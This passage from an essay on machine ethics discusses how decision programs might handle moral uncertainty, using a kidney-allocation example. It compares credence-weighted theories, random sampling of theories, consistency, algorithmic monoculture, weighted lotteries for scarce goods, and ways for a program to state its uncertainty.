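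The comparison does not justify the robot's choice. Each theory scores the left room exactly one point higher, so the left room would score one point higher overall with any single pair of credences. The right room scores higher only because the robot uses different credences for the two rooms. In the Berkeley example, the overall rate poorly reflects how departments treated women, which suggests that the robot should trust the theories' unanimous ranking. The adjustment also fails to address the original worry. Both theories rely on the unreliable forecast to assess the left room, so the robot multiplies both credences by 0.1, and rescaling cancels the change. It would be better to treat the forecast's unreliability as doubt about the facts and lower the expected value of saving the insulin under both theories.

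### Where randomness enters

None of these designs needs to make random choices after training. During training, Ecoffet and Lehman's variance-voting agents took some actions at random to find out where different actions led. The share of random actions started at one in ten and fell to none.

A designer can introduce randomness by having the agent pick one theory, with a probability equal to its credence, and follow it. Ecoffet and Lehman discuss this method, which is closely related to the sortition model, under the name *Random Dictator*. In the kidney case it would pick Ana 55% of the time, Ben 45% and Cara never. If the hospital asked twice, the two answers would conflict about half the time.

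Ecoffet and Lehman's main objection is that repeatedly drawing a moral theory at random can make a rare disaster likely. Suppose an agent could shut down the internet forever, and its designers have a credence of 0.1% in a theory hostile to all technology. If the agent draws a theory for every decision, the chance that it shuts down the internet at least once is 63% after 1,000 decisions and over 99% after 5,000. Drawing once and keeping the result would reduce the risk for a single agent, but many teams may deploy many agents, each with its own draw, and a team would have to draw again whenever it revised its credences.

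The sampling step that makes chatbots' answers vary has even less to recommend it, since its odds need not match anyone's credences.

### What a steady answer gives people

Equal treatment is the most obvious reason for a machine to give the same answer every time. Suppose two hospitals each submit records for three patients, and the two sets of records are identical, but the program gives a kidney to Cara at one hospital and to Ana's counterpart at the other. Cara's counterpart has missed out on a kidney, and nobody could tell her why. A program that always gave the same answer might still be unfair, for example by ranking one ethnic group last every time. But Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that a single program may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the outcomes depend directly on one ranking.

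Consistent answers also protect against people who keep asking until they get the answer they want. Suppose a chatbot favours Ana only one time in ten. If her doctor asks ten times, there is a 65% chance that at least one answer will favour her, and the doctor can show the committee only that one. Giving the same answer to identical wording offers limited protection, because the doctor could rephrase the question. The program would have to give the same answer to every fair description of the case, which is much harder. If the hospital wants a lottery, it can draw once and record the result, so asking again returns the same answer.

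Robinson lists predictability among the potential benefits of letting machines decide. Patients and doctors who know a rule can plan around it and can object to it before it affects them.

Repeatable decisions are also easier to investigate. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4 million job applications screened by one company's algorithms, which used applicants' results in online games to decide whether to recommend them. Because an algorithm always gave the same score for the same data, the researchers could calculate what would have happened if everyone had applied for every job. Every applicant would have been recommended by at least one algorithm. Nobody could rerun a human recruiter's decisions like this. A program that uses random numbers can be just as easy to investigate if its operators save the numbers.

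Cox (2026) disputes the common assumption that human decision-makers explain themselves better than machines in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, an article about whether people have a right to a human judge. People want an *aligned* explanation, in which the reasons a judge gives are the reasons that produced the decision. Cox argues that judges who don't know what they ought to do, and respond rationally to that uncertainty, will generally not provide one. For instance, a judge torn between two readings of a law might choose a narrow ruling because it would be tolerable on both, then write an opinion that defends only one of the readings.

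A program like Bogosian's could explain its choices better, because the table of scores and credences for the three patients is a complete account of how it chose Cara. A chatbot's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, however consistent its answers are.

### One mistake, repeated

The most serious argument for variation is that a widely used program repeats its mistakes wherever it is used. A doctor who misjudges how to weigh benefit against waiting time harms their own patients, but if every hospital uses a program that makes the same mistake, the same kind of patient loses out at every hospital.

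In the hiring study, among people who applied for ten jobs that used the company's algorithms, the algorithms rejected 4% for all ten. They rejected 41.8% of applications on average, and if each application independently had that chance of rejection, only about 0.02% of applicants would be rejected ten times in a row. That comparison is rough, because some jobs are harder to get and some applicants are less suited to any of them. In a more careful comparison, Bommasani and colleagues found that applicants would need to send 25 applications each to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the rejections were independent.

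Hedden and Raghavan reply that using the same algorithm everywhere need not exclude more people. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten candidates will go without a job no matter how many algorithms the employers use. Using different algorithms doesn't protect any particular candidate either. A candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can still get no job if each algorithm ranks a different person first.

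This reply works well for kidneys, because their number is fixed and varying the program's answers would not create more. It is weaker for decisions without a fixed supply. If hospitals all use the same program to decide whether a patient may join the waiting list, one mistake could keep someone off every list, while a second program might have let them on.

Hedden and Raghavan find it a more convincing objection that a single system may explore too little. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options of unknown quality, each taking the option that had done better so far. Society more often failed to identify the better option when everyone shared the same information than when separate groups learned independently. A run of bad luck with the better option could lead everyone to abandon it permanently.

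Hospitals never see how long a rejected patient would have lived with the kidney, so they may not discover that the program underestimates how long some patients would survive. Giving kidneys to some rejected patients would provide evidence about survival, but not about how much years of life matter compared with waiting time.

Variety among judges can also improve a single answer. In another simulation, employers hired from 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each candidate's quality. They hired the best people when they all used the average of many independent estimates, slightly worse people when each employer used its own estimate, and worse still when they all shared a single estimate. A hospital could likewise combine the judgements of several programs or doctors into one ranking and apply it to every patient. It would gain from their disagreement without making any patient's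 chances depend on who was on duty. But averaging removes only independent errors, and programs that learn from similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

### Drawing lots for scarce goods

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) defends randomness on grounds of fairness. It relies on the philosopher John Broome's view that a person who needs a kidney has a *claim* to it, even if someone else's claim is slightly stronger. Suppose one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with the kidney and another has a 49% chance. A program that always picks the higher number gives the second patient no chance of getting the kidney. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims gives the first patient a 51% chance of getting it and the second a 49% chance.

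The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that weighted lotteries can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. If two patients' chances of survival are 99% and 1%, it would be terrible for the second patient to win the kidney. But on average the lottery saves 0.0098 fewer lives per kidney than always choosing the stronger patient, both in this case (0.9802 instead of 0.99) and when the chances are 51% and 49% (0.5002 instead of 0.51). So the objection must be about how badly the lottery treats the stronger patient on the rare occasions when the weaker one wins.

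Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery. The people with the strongest claims receive the resource for certain, those with the weakest do not, and only people near the cut-off enter the draw. In their simulations with at least three decision-makers, a partial lottery that reduced expected benefit by 2% also reduced, by more than 20%, the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected.

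They also tested lotteries on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. They trained 11 versions of a prediction model on different samples of the data. People whom all 11 versions placed in the top quarter for risk got help automatically. People whom only some versions placed there entered a draw, with better odds the more versions agreed. With one type of model, the draw allocated 32% of the places, and the share of all places that went to people who did stay unemployed fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. The share fell so little because the model could barely tell the people in the draw apart.

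Hedden and Raghavan are not convinced that unequal claims call for a lottery. Broome finds it implausible that a slightly weaker claim should earn no chance, but they note that he gives no further argument, and they suggest that fairness may simply favour the strongest claim. They add that even if Broome is right, giving everyone some chance is not always an improvement. If the fair chances are 90% and 10%, choosing the first person outright is closer to fair than tossing a coin.

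The kidney studies suggested that ordinary inconsistency in human judgement is no substitute for a designed lottery. Jain and colleagues add that social biases concentrate the bad outcomes of this inconsistency on people from marginalised groups. They exclude criminal justice from their proposal. Defendants do not compete for a limited number of acquittals, so each is owed an attempt to find out whether the accusation is true.

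### Choosing a rule or judging each case

Even if lotteries suit only close claims to scarce goods, Cox also argues against programming in one objective to settle everything else. Supporters of machine judges often maintain that people are entitled only to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Cox replies that we may not know which decision is better, and that picking an objective anyway is irrational in two ways.

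Picking one objective can violate *dominance*, the principle that we should not pass over an option that is at least as good on every theory and better on some. Suppose Ana and Dan would each gain 20 years of life from a kidney, but Dan has waited five years longer. A program that considers only benefit treats them as tied and might choose Ana, although Dan does as well on the benefit theory and better on the queue theory. Picking one objective also ignores how much is at stake on the other theories. The same program would give the kidney to someone who would gain one extra day of life rather than to someone who had waited ten years longer.

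Bogosian's design avoids both problems, but it doesn't settle whether to resolve moral uncertainty with one rule for many cases or separately in each case, which Cox considers the crucial question. The two approaches can conflict. A hospital deciding case by case might use the weighted totals for every kidney. If it planned for 100 kidneys at once, it could instead reserve 55 for the patients who would gain the most and 45 for those who had waited longest. Cara might get a kidney under the first policy but not the second.

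Cox gives no general answer. A self-driving car has no time to deliberate during a crash, and even human drivers rely on rules of thumb, so its designers probably have to choose a rule in advance. Courts exist partly to confront hard cases, which is a reason to judge each one individually. Kidney allocation has features of both. The decision is urgent when an organ arrives, but the hospital has months beforehand to debate the rule.

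### Other ways to express doubt

Varying its verdicts would be a very inefficient way for a program to communicate its uncertainty. If it chose between Ana and Ben by Random Dictator, the hospital would need nearly 400 answers to estimate the program's credences to within five percentage points, whereas the program could report them in one sentence. The table compares several ways to handle the three patients.

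| Approach | What the hospital receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State confidence | Cara, unless the credence in the benefit theory is below 0.41 or above 0.68 | The numbers may look more reliable than they are |
| Present several views | Ana on benefit, Ben on waiting time, Cara as a compromise | Doctors may pick the view that suits them |
| Defer to people | The records, but no recommendation | The committee may be inconsistent too |
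| Fixed rules, with judgement elsewhere | A ranking that never counts income or race | Someone must decide when a rule applies |
| Draw lots between close claims | One name from a recorded draw | Cara may lose to someone with a slightly weaker claim |

Stating confidence suits the kidney case because the committee can see what would change the answer. The range from 0.41 to 0.68 may be more useful to its members than the 0.55, since they can check whether their own view falls inside it. But the range is based on the assumptions that the two theories are the only serious ones and that the program has scored them properly.

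Presenting several views is more useful to people who still have time to think. Szabo and Modgil go further and imagine a conversation between a user, Sally, and an assistant planning her holiday. Sally prefers Malaga to Lanzarote because of the carbon footprint. The assistant reminds her that she usually insists on good-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. She answers that the weather will be lovely, so she will spend little time in the hotel and cost matters less on this trip. The assistant learns why her priorities changed, which her choices alone would not have shown. A kidney committee could use a program in the same way, to ask its members why they ranked Ben first last month and Cara first today.

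Deferring to people makes sense when they ought to bear the responsibility, but it passes the uncertainty to them without resolving it. Participants in the kidney studies changed their answers most often on the pairs that divided opinion, and those are the cases a cautious program would refer to people. A committee deciding such cases would need its own safeguards, such as recording its reasons and comparing new cases with old ones.

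Fixed rules are most valuable where a mistake would be catastrophic or where people have a strong incentive to argue for exceptions. A rule against shutting down the internet removes that option before the program applies any moral theory, however improbable, that might favour it. But rules fail in situations nobody foresaw when writing them. Szabo and Modgil mention a ban on vehicles in a park, which should not stop an ambulance. Two-level utilitarianism deals with this by returning to first principles in new situations, but the program must then judge which situations are new, and if it does so inconsistently, its verdicts will also be inconsistent.

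A hospital allocating the kidney could combine several of these approaches. It could publish its rule and credences, return the same ranking whenever the records are the same, show the committee how close the result was, and hold a single recorded lottery if two patients are practically tied. The rule would still change sometimes. If the hospital lowered its credence in the benefit theory from 0.55 to 0.40 in June, Ben would get a kidney that Cara would have received in May. The hospital would be treating two identical cases unequally, but it could tell Cara when and why the rule changed.
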